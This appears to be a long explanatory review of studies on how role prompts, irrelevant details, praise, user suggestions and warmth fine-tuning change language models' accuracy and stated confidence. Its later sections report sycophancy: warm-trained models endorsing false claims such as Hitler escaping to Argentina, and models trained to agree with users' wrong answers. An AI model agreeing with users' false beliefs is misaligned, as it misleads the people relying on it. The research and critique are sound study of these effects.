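They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions, mostly from MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH, a collection of harder mathematics problems.

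Depending on the model and the type of expert, matching roles met the first requirement in 78 to 100% of tasks, but these include tasks where the role made no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results. Roles tailored to each question did not significantly hurt it on any task, and a moderately specific role, such as an expert in ancient history instead of history in general, significantly helped on 37%. Very narrow experts hurt Gemma-2-27B on 22% of tasks and helped it on half as many.

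Specific roles did somewhat better than general ones across all the models. Moderately and very specific roles gave a significant average gain, but a fixed role such as "expert in biology" did not. The effects were small. Each step up in specialization added 0.8 percentage points, each step up in education 0.7, and each step closer to the right subject 0.2. The last figure is consistent with the 0.4-point advantage Zheng and colleagues found for matching roles.

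The models did worst on the second requirement. The researchers gave them one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, such as "Your favorite color is green", and judged each model on each task by the name or colour that gave the worst result. By this measure, irrelevant details significantly affected accuracy on 14 to 59% of tasks, mostly for the worse, and the largest losses were almost 30 points.

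Choosing the worst of several details exaggerates the harm, just as choosing the best of eleven sentences exaggerated the benefits of EmotionPrompt. If none of the names or colours mattered, but each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful on a given task, at least one of the six colours would look harmful on 14% of tasks and at least one of the twelve names on 26%. Chance could explain the lowest rates of harm in the study but not the highest. Names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly on average, a result that doesn't depend on choosing the worst, so some of the harm is real.

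Larger models were no more resistant to irrelevant details than smaller ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the models to ignore such details, and also tried having them answer without a role and then revise the answer in the role. Both methods reduced the harm in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B but made the smaller models worse. For most users, leaving the irrelevant details out is simpler.

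### When to leave the role out

Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) found in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* that role-play prompts made Llama 3 worse on 7 of 12 reasoning datasets, whereas GPT-3.5 had improved on 10 of 12 in the original role-play study. To try to use a role only on questions where it helps, they proposed answering every question twice, with and without the role, and having a language model choose the better answer.

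Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, built a system called PRISM that chooses whether to use a role before answering. They first measured how roles affect MMLU accuracy. It was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a role of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, that is about 500 fewer right answers with the short role and about 740 fewer with the long one.

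Hu and colleagues suggest that a role pushes the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, and that a longer role does so more strongly. They didn't test a neutral text of the same length, so the extra words alone might have lowered accuracy.

The scoring method also matters. After five worked examples, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as its answer, rather than having it write one out. In a later test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8% with a role. Random guessing would score about 25%, so this looks more like a disruption of the letter probabilities than a loss of knowledge. The role also wasn't an expert one, because Hu and colleagues used a general description of a helpful assistant for social science and miscellaneous subjects.

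PRISM works as follows.

1. The model writes questions suited to each of twelve roles, eight of them experts and four of them general characters such as a critic.
2. It answers each question once with the role and once without.
3. The same model compares the two answers twice, with their order swapped. The role wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
4. A small network, called the gate, learns to predict from the question whether the role will win.
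5. An adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to the model, learns to produce the winning answers without the role prompt.
6. For a new question, the gate switches the adapter on if it predicts that the role would help. Otherwise, the original model answers.

The table compares the plain model, the model with an expert role for every question, and PRISM. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended tasks, such as writing an email or explaining an idea. Another language model scores the replies from 1 to 10. The last two models were further trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

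| Model | MMLU: plain | MMLU: role | MMLU: PRISM | MT-Bench: plain | MT-Bench: role | MT-Bench: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 71.7% | 7.56 | 7.53 | 7.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 59.8% | 8.74 | 7.16 | 8.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 7.23 | 7.46 | 7.76 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 52.7% | 6.51 | 6.73 | 6.70 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 52.6% | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.81 |

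PRISM avoided nearly all the losses on MMLU, but it didn't raise any model's score. It protected factual accuracy mostly by leaving the role out. On Qwen2.5-7B, its gate switched the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions.

All of these models are small. Zheng and colleagues found no comparable drop in accuracy on MMLU with short roles, so the drops in the table may depend on the scoring method and the length of the prompt.

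### Better content or a judge's taste?

Hu and colleagues report that expert roles improved MT-Bench scores in five of eight categories, including gains of 0.40 in reasoning, 0.60 in science and 0.65 in extracting information from a text. Scores fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in humanities and 0.10 in mathematics. Each category has only ten tasks, and the margin of error on Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning score was about half a point, which is larger than the 0.40 gain.

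Some of the improvement is in form. In one task, the model drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. Without an assigned role, its email scored 7. When assigned the role of a professional writer, the model added a subject line, a polite opening and a list of points for the supervisor to consider, and the email scored 9. Many people would prefer the second email, but neither version contains facts that could be right or wrong.

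The judge did give some wrong answers low scores. When asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36 without a role and scored 9. When assigned the role of a mathematician, it got the problem wrong and scored 1.5.

Direct evidence that a bias toward long answers can hide such mistakes comes from an early version of PRISM, in which each model scored its own answers one at a time. Mistral-7B scored the mathematician's answers higher in 68 of 100 comparisons, but under a separate judge, Qwen3-32B, the role lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral was rewarding the longer, step-by-step layout.

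They then showed the model both answers together and swapped their order. Swapping corrects for a preference for the first answer, but a judge biased toward long answers can still choose the longer one both times. The MT-Bench scores come from a judge that rated one answer at a time, the method that had produced misleading ratings when Mistral was the judge. Qwen3-32B is a stronger judge, but the gains could still partly reflect its biases.

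In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy separately from other qualities. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

| Quality | No role | General expert role | Detailed role chosen for the question |
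|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The detailed roles made answers longer, more technical and harder to follow, but no more accurate. The accuracy score is a judge's opinion, not a count of correct answers, but the result is consistent with the tests that used answer keys. If the judge favoured professional language, the expert answers should have scored higher for accuracy, and they didn't.

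An answer that sounds deeper may also contain more unchecked claims, so *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) measures unsupported details about the real world separately from depth of expertise.

Human experts may struggle to see the improvements that AI judges report. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to compare answers from models in medical and non-medical roles. The researchers used only cases where three AI judges had agreed on which role did best. Even so, the clinicians reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements about the quality of the reasoning.

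### What roles do change

Roles are more useful when the user wants a different kind of answer. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* gives the example of a compliance officer and a sales executive, two roles that lead a model to point out different risks and opportunities in the same proposal. The answers may differ a good deal without either being more accurate.

Whether a detailed role improves an answer depends on the question. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, detailed roles scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38), where caution and structure are useful. They scored lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44), where extra terminology and caveats got in the way.

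A role can also change how often a model refuses. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the role of a safety monitor and tested it on 79 prompts designed to trick it into harmful replies. It refused 70.9% of them, compared with 53.2% without the role.

A shift in emphasis sometimes also affects accuracy. Abdullahi and colleagues tested five medical models on 1,466 emergency patients with suspected strokes or mini-strokes and 201 routine cases. The models had to decide whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor or seek emergency care. Assigning them the role of emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 points on the emergency patients and lowered it by about 10 points on the routine cases.

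A simple explanation is that the role made the models quicker to recommend emergency care, which was right more often in the first group than in the second. Describing the physician as bold or cautious had less predictable effects. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B recommended emergency care for more patients when the physician was cautious than when the physician was bold (72% against 69%), but MedGemma-27B did the opposite. An emergency role may suit a hospital department where most cases are urgent. Someone at home wondering whether to call an ambulance can't choose the right role without knowing how serious the problem is.

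## Effects on confidence and calibration

A role or a passing remark can change a model's stated confidence with little change in its accuracy. The best evidence comes from tests of roles such as "expert" and "layman" on models from 2024, and of remarks such as praise on three small models. These shifts matter most to people who use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

### The same answers, stated more confidently

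Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. With a plain prompt, it gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 25 are right. A new framing raises the 90% ratings to 98% and the 60% ratings to 82% without changing any answers. The user checks only answers below 80% confidence and spots every mistake among them.

| | Plain prompt | New framing |
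|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average stated confidence | 75% | 90% |
| ECE (expected calibration error) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Answers checked | 50 | 0 |
| Mistakes caught | 25 | 0 |
| Mistakes missed | 5 | 30 |

The model still gives its weaker answers lower confidence than its stronger ones. If the user knew about the shift, they could raise the limit to 90% and catch the same 25 mistakes. But someone who sees only the new figures can't know that 82% now means what 60% meant before.

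Accepting only answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% can let errors through, even without any special framing in the prompt. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives results for Llama-3-8B on 500 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The model's wrong answers had an average stated confidence of 82%. Further training in calibration lowered that average to 34%.

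A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence figures are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as in the earlier example of a model that gives every answer 60%. When Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to reason step by step on GSM8K in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, it got 93.6% of the problems right and gave every answer 100% confidence, for an ECE of only 0.064. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem when models judge whether one thing directly causes another. Step-by-step prompts lowered Gemma-4-E4B's ECE on three sets of questions but didn't consistently make its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

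### Experts, laypeople and demographic roles

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o answer physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU and GPQA in the role of an expert in the subject, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. For each role, they measured the gap between the model's average confidence and its accuracy, then compared it with the gap when the model had no role.

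All three models gave confidence estimates that were too high for the expert role and too low for the layperson role, relative to their estimates without a role. Llama and GPT-4o also gave low estimates for the random person role, while Claude's were more balanced. Accuracy stayed roughly constant across roles, so the differences came mainly from the confidence estimates.

This result is harder to interpret because the prompts for answers and confidence differed. To collect answers, Xu and colleagues told the model that it was the expert or layperson. To collect confidence, they described an expert or layperson called "A" and asked how many of ten questions A could answer. A real physicist should beat a layperson on physics questions, so a higher estimate for the physicist is reasonable. It is wrong only as a prediction of the model's own answers, which the role didn't improve.

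The demographic test avoids this problem because both prompts gave the model the same role. Each role combined a race, a gender and an age group, and the model had to estimate how many questions it could answer correctly as that person. Llama and Claude were underconfident in every group. They were less confident when playing women than when playing men, and less confident when playing people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than people in between, though their accuracy changed little. GPT-4o's confidence was about the same for every gender and age group.

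The findings on race are less clear. The paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than the others, but its results section describes Llama as especially underconfident in Asian roles. The age and gender results are therefore better evidence that stated confidence can follow a stereotype.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu and colleagues also tested whether models estimate their accuracy better when they don't have to answer at the same time. Their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, has two steps:

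1. The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, without answering any.
2. In a separate prompt, it answers the ten questions by letter.

The table gives GPT-4o's ECE with this method and two others. In one, the model gave a confidence figure with each answer. In the other, it answered ten questions and estimated its score in the same reply.

| Questions | Figure with each answer | Score estimate with ten answers | Score estimate before answering |
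|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA physics | 0.434 | 0.322 | 0.211 |
| GPQA chemistry | 0.485 | 0.306 | 0.161 |
| GPQA biology | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| High-school biology | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.061 |

On the hard physics and chemistry questions, about half of the improvement came from asking about ten questions at once, and the rest came from separating the estimate from the answers. On easy questions, the method could make calibration worse. In college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% right, it raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.014 to 0.171 for Llama and from 0.042 to 0.171 for Claude.

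Xu and colleagues report that the method cut GPT-4o's average expected calibration error (ECE) by 58% compared with asking for a confidence figure with each answer. Their results for the nine combinations of subject and level give a smaller but still large reduction of 43%, from 0.232 to 0.132. The 58% seems to come from swapping GPT-4o's averages with Claude's, which fell from 0.332 to 0.138.

The method also worked on 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA. When GPT-4o gave its confidence with each answer, it averaged 87% confidence and got 31% right. When it estimated its score beforehand, its estimates averaged 25% and it got 36% right. Estimating beforehand thus reduced the gap between average confidence and accuracy from 56 points to 11. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06, or 6 points, for the estimates made beforehand can't be correct, because ECE is never smaller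 than this gap.

The main drawback for someone deciding which answers to check is that one estimate covers ten questions. A user who sees a forecast of six right answers out of ten can expect four mistakes but won't know which answers are wrong.

### Confident, cautious and anxious roles

Telling a model to be confident doesn't always make it state higher confidence. Xiong and colleagues put "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" before a step-by-step prompt for GPT-3.5. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.274 with the confident role and 0.281 with the cautious one, and the distribution of stated confidence looked nearly the same.

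GPT-3.5 had almost no room to become more confident. With the confident role, it got 71% of the questions right. If it was overconfident at every level, as models in this study usually were, an ECE of 0.274 means its average confidence was about 98%. The cautious role could have lowered that figure considerably but didn't. The roles in the later study may have had more effect because "layman" implies a lack of knowledge, whereas "cautious" describes a manner. The two studies also used different models and asked for confidence in different ways.

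Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, used longer personality descriptions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 with high and low versions of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The models rated a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, then stated their confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. A rating counted as correct if it matched a human assessor's.

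The low-conscientiousness role, which described a casual, disorganized person, lowered confidence in wrong ratings in all 24 combinations of model, prompt and test set. The high-neuroticism role did so for most models. Both roles also tended to lower confidence in correct ratings. The high-conscientiousness role made several models more confident in correct ratings but was less effective at lowering confidence in wrong ones.

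Chen and colleagues conclude that low conscientiousness gave the best overall balance, but their measure of balance can reward a model simply for being less confident. It combines

R(O) = 1 − average confidence in wrong answers

R(U) = average confidence in right answers

into a single score, 2 × R(O) × R(U) / (R(O) + R(U)). Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.42. If it gave every answer 50% confidence instead, it would be underconfident but score 0.50. The results therefore show that personality roles change stated confidence, but not that they improve calibration.

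Personality also changed the ratings. On one test set, the low-agreeableness role raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human assessors from 0.246 to 0.283, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that a more critical role offsets a tendency to rate passages too generously. Relevance is partly a matter of judgement, so a stricter role can bring a model's ratings closer to human ones without giving it more knowledge. The result may therefore not apply to factual questions.

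A role can also affect an answer's wording and its confidence score differently. Xiao and colleagues suggest that expert roles led GPT-4o mini to use more cautious language in open-ended answers. An expert role might therefore add caveats to an answer but also raise its confidence score. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured both wording and confidence scores in the same answers.

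### Internal probabilities

Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible next token a score. Researchers can take the scores for the answer letters and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(A) = exp(z(A)) / (exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B)) + exp(z(C)) + exp(z(D)))

where z is a letter's score. If the scores for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The model's internal confidence in A is then 61%, even if it writes "I am 90% sure".

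Internal probabilities come directly from the calculation that produces the answer, but they can also be badly calibrated. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) compares them with stated confidence on a test of recognizing emotions. The open models had average internal probabilities of 92% to 99.8% but were right only 71% to 84% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, which was right 84% of the time, was overconfident by its internal probabilities but underconfident by its stated confidence, which averaged only 47%. The stated figure was converted from a five-point scale, which may explain part of the gap, since a middle rating need not mean a 50% chance of being right.

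A model can also assign a high probability to false text. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that chocolate milk comes from brown cows. Each word follows naturally from the last, so the model may give every word a high probability. Reasoning before an answer can cause a similar problem. Once the model has written that the answer must be B, the letter B is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was unsound.

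### Approval, criticism and irrelevant remarks

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The two were only weakly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.135 on eight sets of questions with fixed answer options. Models further trained to follow instructions were less well calibrated than the base versions, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 against 0.191.

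The researchers tested the effect of the user's attitude on only three of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B, by putting a short remark before the prompt. Some remarks approved of the model's last answer or called the model a genius, others called its work "total crap", and others were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In a separate condition, they told the model to report confidence that reflected its internal probabilities.

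| Addition to the prompt | Average stated confidence, out of 10 | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to reflect internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its link with internal confidence. Each change was significant at the 5% level. The instruction to report internal probabilities did not significantly change either measure.

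The irrelevant remarks, which serve as a neutral control, raised confidence by 0.23 points, compared with 0.18 for criticism and 0.38 for approval. Criticism therefore had no visible effect beyond that of adding text. Approval may have had one, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the 0.15-point difference between approval and the irrelevant remarks could be due to chance. With a stricter threshold to allow for six comparisons, only the rise after approval would remain significant.

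Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy for each kind of remark, so their figures can't show whether calibration got worse. The tests in an earlier section gave little reason to expect praise to improve answers, but they used other models. The three models here also appear to be base versions, which haven't had the further training that chat assistants get and may respond differently to praise.

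Approval raised confidence by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15 in the invented example. A 4-point rise would affect a user with an 80% threshold only when an answer's confidence was already between 76% and 80%.

Other parts of the prompt can also shift models' confidence scores. When Zhang and colleagues included worked examples with very high confidence scores, the models tended to give scores of 8 to 10. When two examples had the same score, the models' scores varied less.

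A model's stated confidence can help rank its answers even if the scores aren't accurate as percentages. In a small test, researchers collected 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. When the model also gave each answer a confidence score and the researchers weighted the votes by those scores, accuracy rose to 78.3%.

There is less evidence about emotional wording. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025) reports that emotional prompts mildly changed correctness and calibration on programming tasks for some models, and the effects varied by model family. It estimated confidence from the probabilities of the models' outputs, so the result doesn't show whether emotional wording changes the confidence that models express in their answers.

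### When the user suggests an answer

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) used 3,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, each asked with and without a suggestion from the user. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Every suggestion wrong | Every suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −16.4 | +19.9 |
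| Mixtral 8x22B | −6.8 | +30.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −19.7 | +30.2 |

The user's stated confidence made a small difference. When the user gave a wrong answer and claimed to be about 80% sure, accuracy fell by 8.8 to 20.3 points, depending on the model. When the user claimed to be only 20% sure, it fell by 6.7 to 17.5 points, a drop 2 to 3 points smaller for each model.

Sicilia and colleagues then tested whether suggestions made it harder to estimate the chance that an answer was right. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

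(p − y)²

where p is the estimated probability that the answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one.

Suggestions mostly did not make the uncertainty estimates less accurate. On the factual and reasoning questions, wrong suggestions left the Brier score almost unchanged, and correct ones improved it by 0.10. Sicilia and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertainty estimates can warn users about errors, even those caused by a suggestion.

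Part of the improvement in the Brier score probably comes from the model being right more often. The score can improve this way even if the estimates are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right with probability a and its estimate is always a, the score is a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 when half the answers are right to 0.09 when 90% are right.

The researchers' other measure supports this explanation. It compares the estimates with a constant guess equal to the overall accuracy, where 0% means no better than that guess and 100% means perfect. The estimates scored 6.5% when every suggestion was wrong and only 2.0% when every suggestion was right, the condition in which the Brier score had improved most. When the researchers added information about whether the user had made a suggestion and how sure the user claimed to be, the scores rose to 7.3% and 13.1%.

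These estimates come from a formula, fitted on questions with known answers, that converts a model's internal probability or stated confidence into a chance of being right. A person chatting with a model would normally see only the unconverted figure, if any.

### Training a model to agree

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training a model to be sycophantic damages its calibration. The training rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers, penalized it for contradicting them, and gave an extra reward for confident wording. As a control, Sahoo fine-tuned another copy on 3,000 TriviaQA questions with correct answers. All versions then answered 1,000 MMLU questions.

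| Version | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Trained to agree | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

Training the model to agree raised its expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.006 compared with the original model, so calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. Sahoo describes the change as consistent in direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

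The training may have been too weak to have much effect. In a check before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the wrong answer in two of three sample prompts, and Sahoo suggests this tendency limited what the model learned. Longer training might do more damage.

The test also leaves out the situations in which sycophancy would matter most, because the MMLU questions didn't include a user's suggestion for the model to agree with. Sahoo measured the internal probabilities of the answer letters, but part of the reward was for confident wording. The model could have learned to sound more certain in conversation without any change in those probabilities.

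## Whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warm, and the warm versions gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than the originals. Shi and colleagues found losses of similar size after training smaller models on the same kind of conversations without changing the tone, and they attribute the losses to the training data. Both groups are partly right, because further training can reduce accuracy whatever its tone, and instructing some models to be warm lowered their scores without any further training.

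### Warm training in five models

Ibrahim and colleagues took their 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats between users and ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings in the warm rewrites. The five models they trained were GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small. Warmth rose little after the second pass through the data, so they tested the models at that point.

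The test questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA (500 each) and from Disinfo, a set of 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other false stories. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version replied, "Many believe that Adolf Hitler did indeed escape from Berlin", and mentioned declassified documents in support.

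Training models to be warm raised their error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. A regression that adjusts for differences between models and question sets gives an average rise of 7.43 points. The increase averaged about 60% relative to the original error rate on each question set. This relative increase was largest on sets such as Disinfo, where the original models made few mistakes.

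The accuracy gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user admired or deferred to the model. It averaged 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

The table shows how many points warm training added to each model's error rate across the four question sets, according to the 2025 version of the study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

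| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

Sadness widened the gap for the two Llama models and Qwen, but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Sadness changed the original models' accuracy by at most 1.3 points, similar to the small effects of emotional wording in earlier tests.

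Much of the 11-point gap for users with false beliefs comes from the warm models making more mistakes even when the user stated no belief, rather than from extra agreement. On otherwise plain questions, a false belief raised the original models' average error rate from 18.7% to 23.5%, and the warm models' from 25.4% to 32.1%. Warm training therefore increased sycophancy, measured as the rise in errors that a false belief causes, from 4.9 points to 6.7. That increase was about twice as large when the user also expressed an emotion.

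### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

On average, warm models had error rates 7.43 points higher than the originals. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points describes the worst cases. The gap reached 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model, user message and stated belief, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest gap was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B when a sad user stated a false belief. GPT-4o's gaps ranged from about 2 to 8 points.

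Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in their institute's announcement of the study that warm training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". On plain questions, the average accuracy of the five models fell from 81.3% to 74.6%, a relative drop of about 8%.

### Ability, length and cold training

Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether the training had damaged the models more generally. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about the same on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. That loss doesn't match the main results, in which Llama-8B lost almost nothing on the plain questions and Mistral-Small, which lost nothing on MMLU, lost 15 points.

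However, an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that a model is still as accurate after warmth training. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that the loss of ability from fine-tuning shows up mostly when models have to write an answer, and MMLU is multiple choice. GSM8K is a better check because the models wrote out their solutions, but it tests arithmetic rather than facts.

Reply length explains little of the effect of warmth training. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length lowered the estimated effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

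As the main control, the researchers had GPT-4o strip the warmth from the rewritten replies, then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on these terse, "cold" versions. Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. On plain questions, Qwen lost 1.2 points of accuracy after cold training and 9.7 after warm training. Llama-70B gained 7.1 points after cold training and lost 4.8 after warm training. If the conversations or the extra training had caused the losses, the cold models should have lost accuracy too.

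### The same conversations with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues argue that the right comparison is a model trained on the same conversations with no tone added. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions:

- No-tone: ChatGPT's original replies.
- Warm: replies rewritten with the instruction to sound like a close friend.
- Adaptive: replies rewritten in a tone that suits the request. The tone is direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medical and other high-stakes subjects, and warm for emotional support.

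They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and an 8B DeepSeek-R1 model on each version. The table gives the original score and the change in points after training.

| Model and test | Original | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 66% | −2 | −6 | −7 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 74% | −9 | −9 | −6 |
| Llama, MedQA | 59% | −2 | −3 | +2 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 39% | −14 | +2 | −9 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 54% | −5 | −9 | −5 |
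| Qwen3, TruthfulQA | 82% | −9 | −6 | −7 |
| Qwen3, MedQA | 66% | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Qwen3, GSM8K | 83% | +1 | −3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 49% | −14 | −5 | −12 |
| DeepSeek, TruthfulQA | 73% | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| DeepSeek, MedQA | 68% | −10 | −9 | −10 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 82% | −27 | −23 | −17 |

On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, which both studies used, the no-tone models lost an average of 6.3 points, the warm models 5.9 and the adaptive models 5.8, so warmth did not add to the average loss. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the mismatch between ShareGPT, which contains long conversations, and the tests, most of which use single factual or reasoning questions.

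One reply from the earlier study fits this explanation. In the 2025 version, Ibrahim and colleagues quote the warm Mistral-Small's answer to a plain trivia question about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in 2000. It began, "I'm sorry for the mix-up earlier. You're absolutely right", although there had been no earlier message, and then gave the wrong name. The model seems to have learned this opening from conversations in which users correct ChatGPT.

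### Does the cold control answer the objection?

Suppose that further training changes accuracy by T whatever the tone, that a warm style adds W and that a cold style adds C. The two comparisons then measure different things:

warm − cold = (T + W) − (T + C) = W − C

warm − no-tone = (T + W) − T = W

On plain questions, the warm version of Qwen-32B scored about 8.5 points lower than the cold version, and the warm version of Llama-70B about 12 points lower. This shows that tone matters, but not how much of the gap comes from warmth lowering accuracy and how much from coldness raising it. Llama-70B's gain after cold training suggests that coldness can help, perhaps because short, direct replies suit quiz questions. Cold training changed Qwen-32B's accuracy little, so warmth could be harmless for that model only if training on the conversations lowered accuracy by nearly 10 points whatever their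 tone, and the cold style happened to restore almost all of it. That is possible but would be a coincidence.

The no-tone control gives a direct estimate of W, which is close to zero. But the no-tone models learned from ChatGPT's original 2023 replies, while the warm models learned from rewritten ones. If the rewriting also fixed errors or tidied the text, this could hide some harm from the warm style.

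The cold control is also incomplete because it left out Llama-8B, the only model that both studies trained. Training used a lower learning rate for GPT-4o's cold version than for its warm one, so each step changed the model less, which may be why the cold version kept more of its accuracy. Qwen-32B and Llama-70B had the same training settings for both tones, so their results are more convincing.

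### How much training each model received

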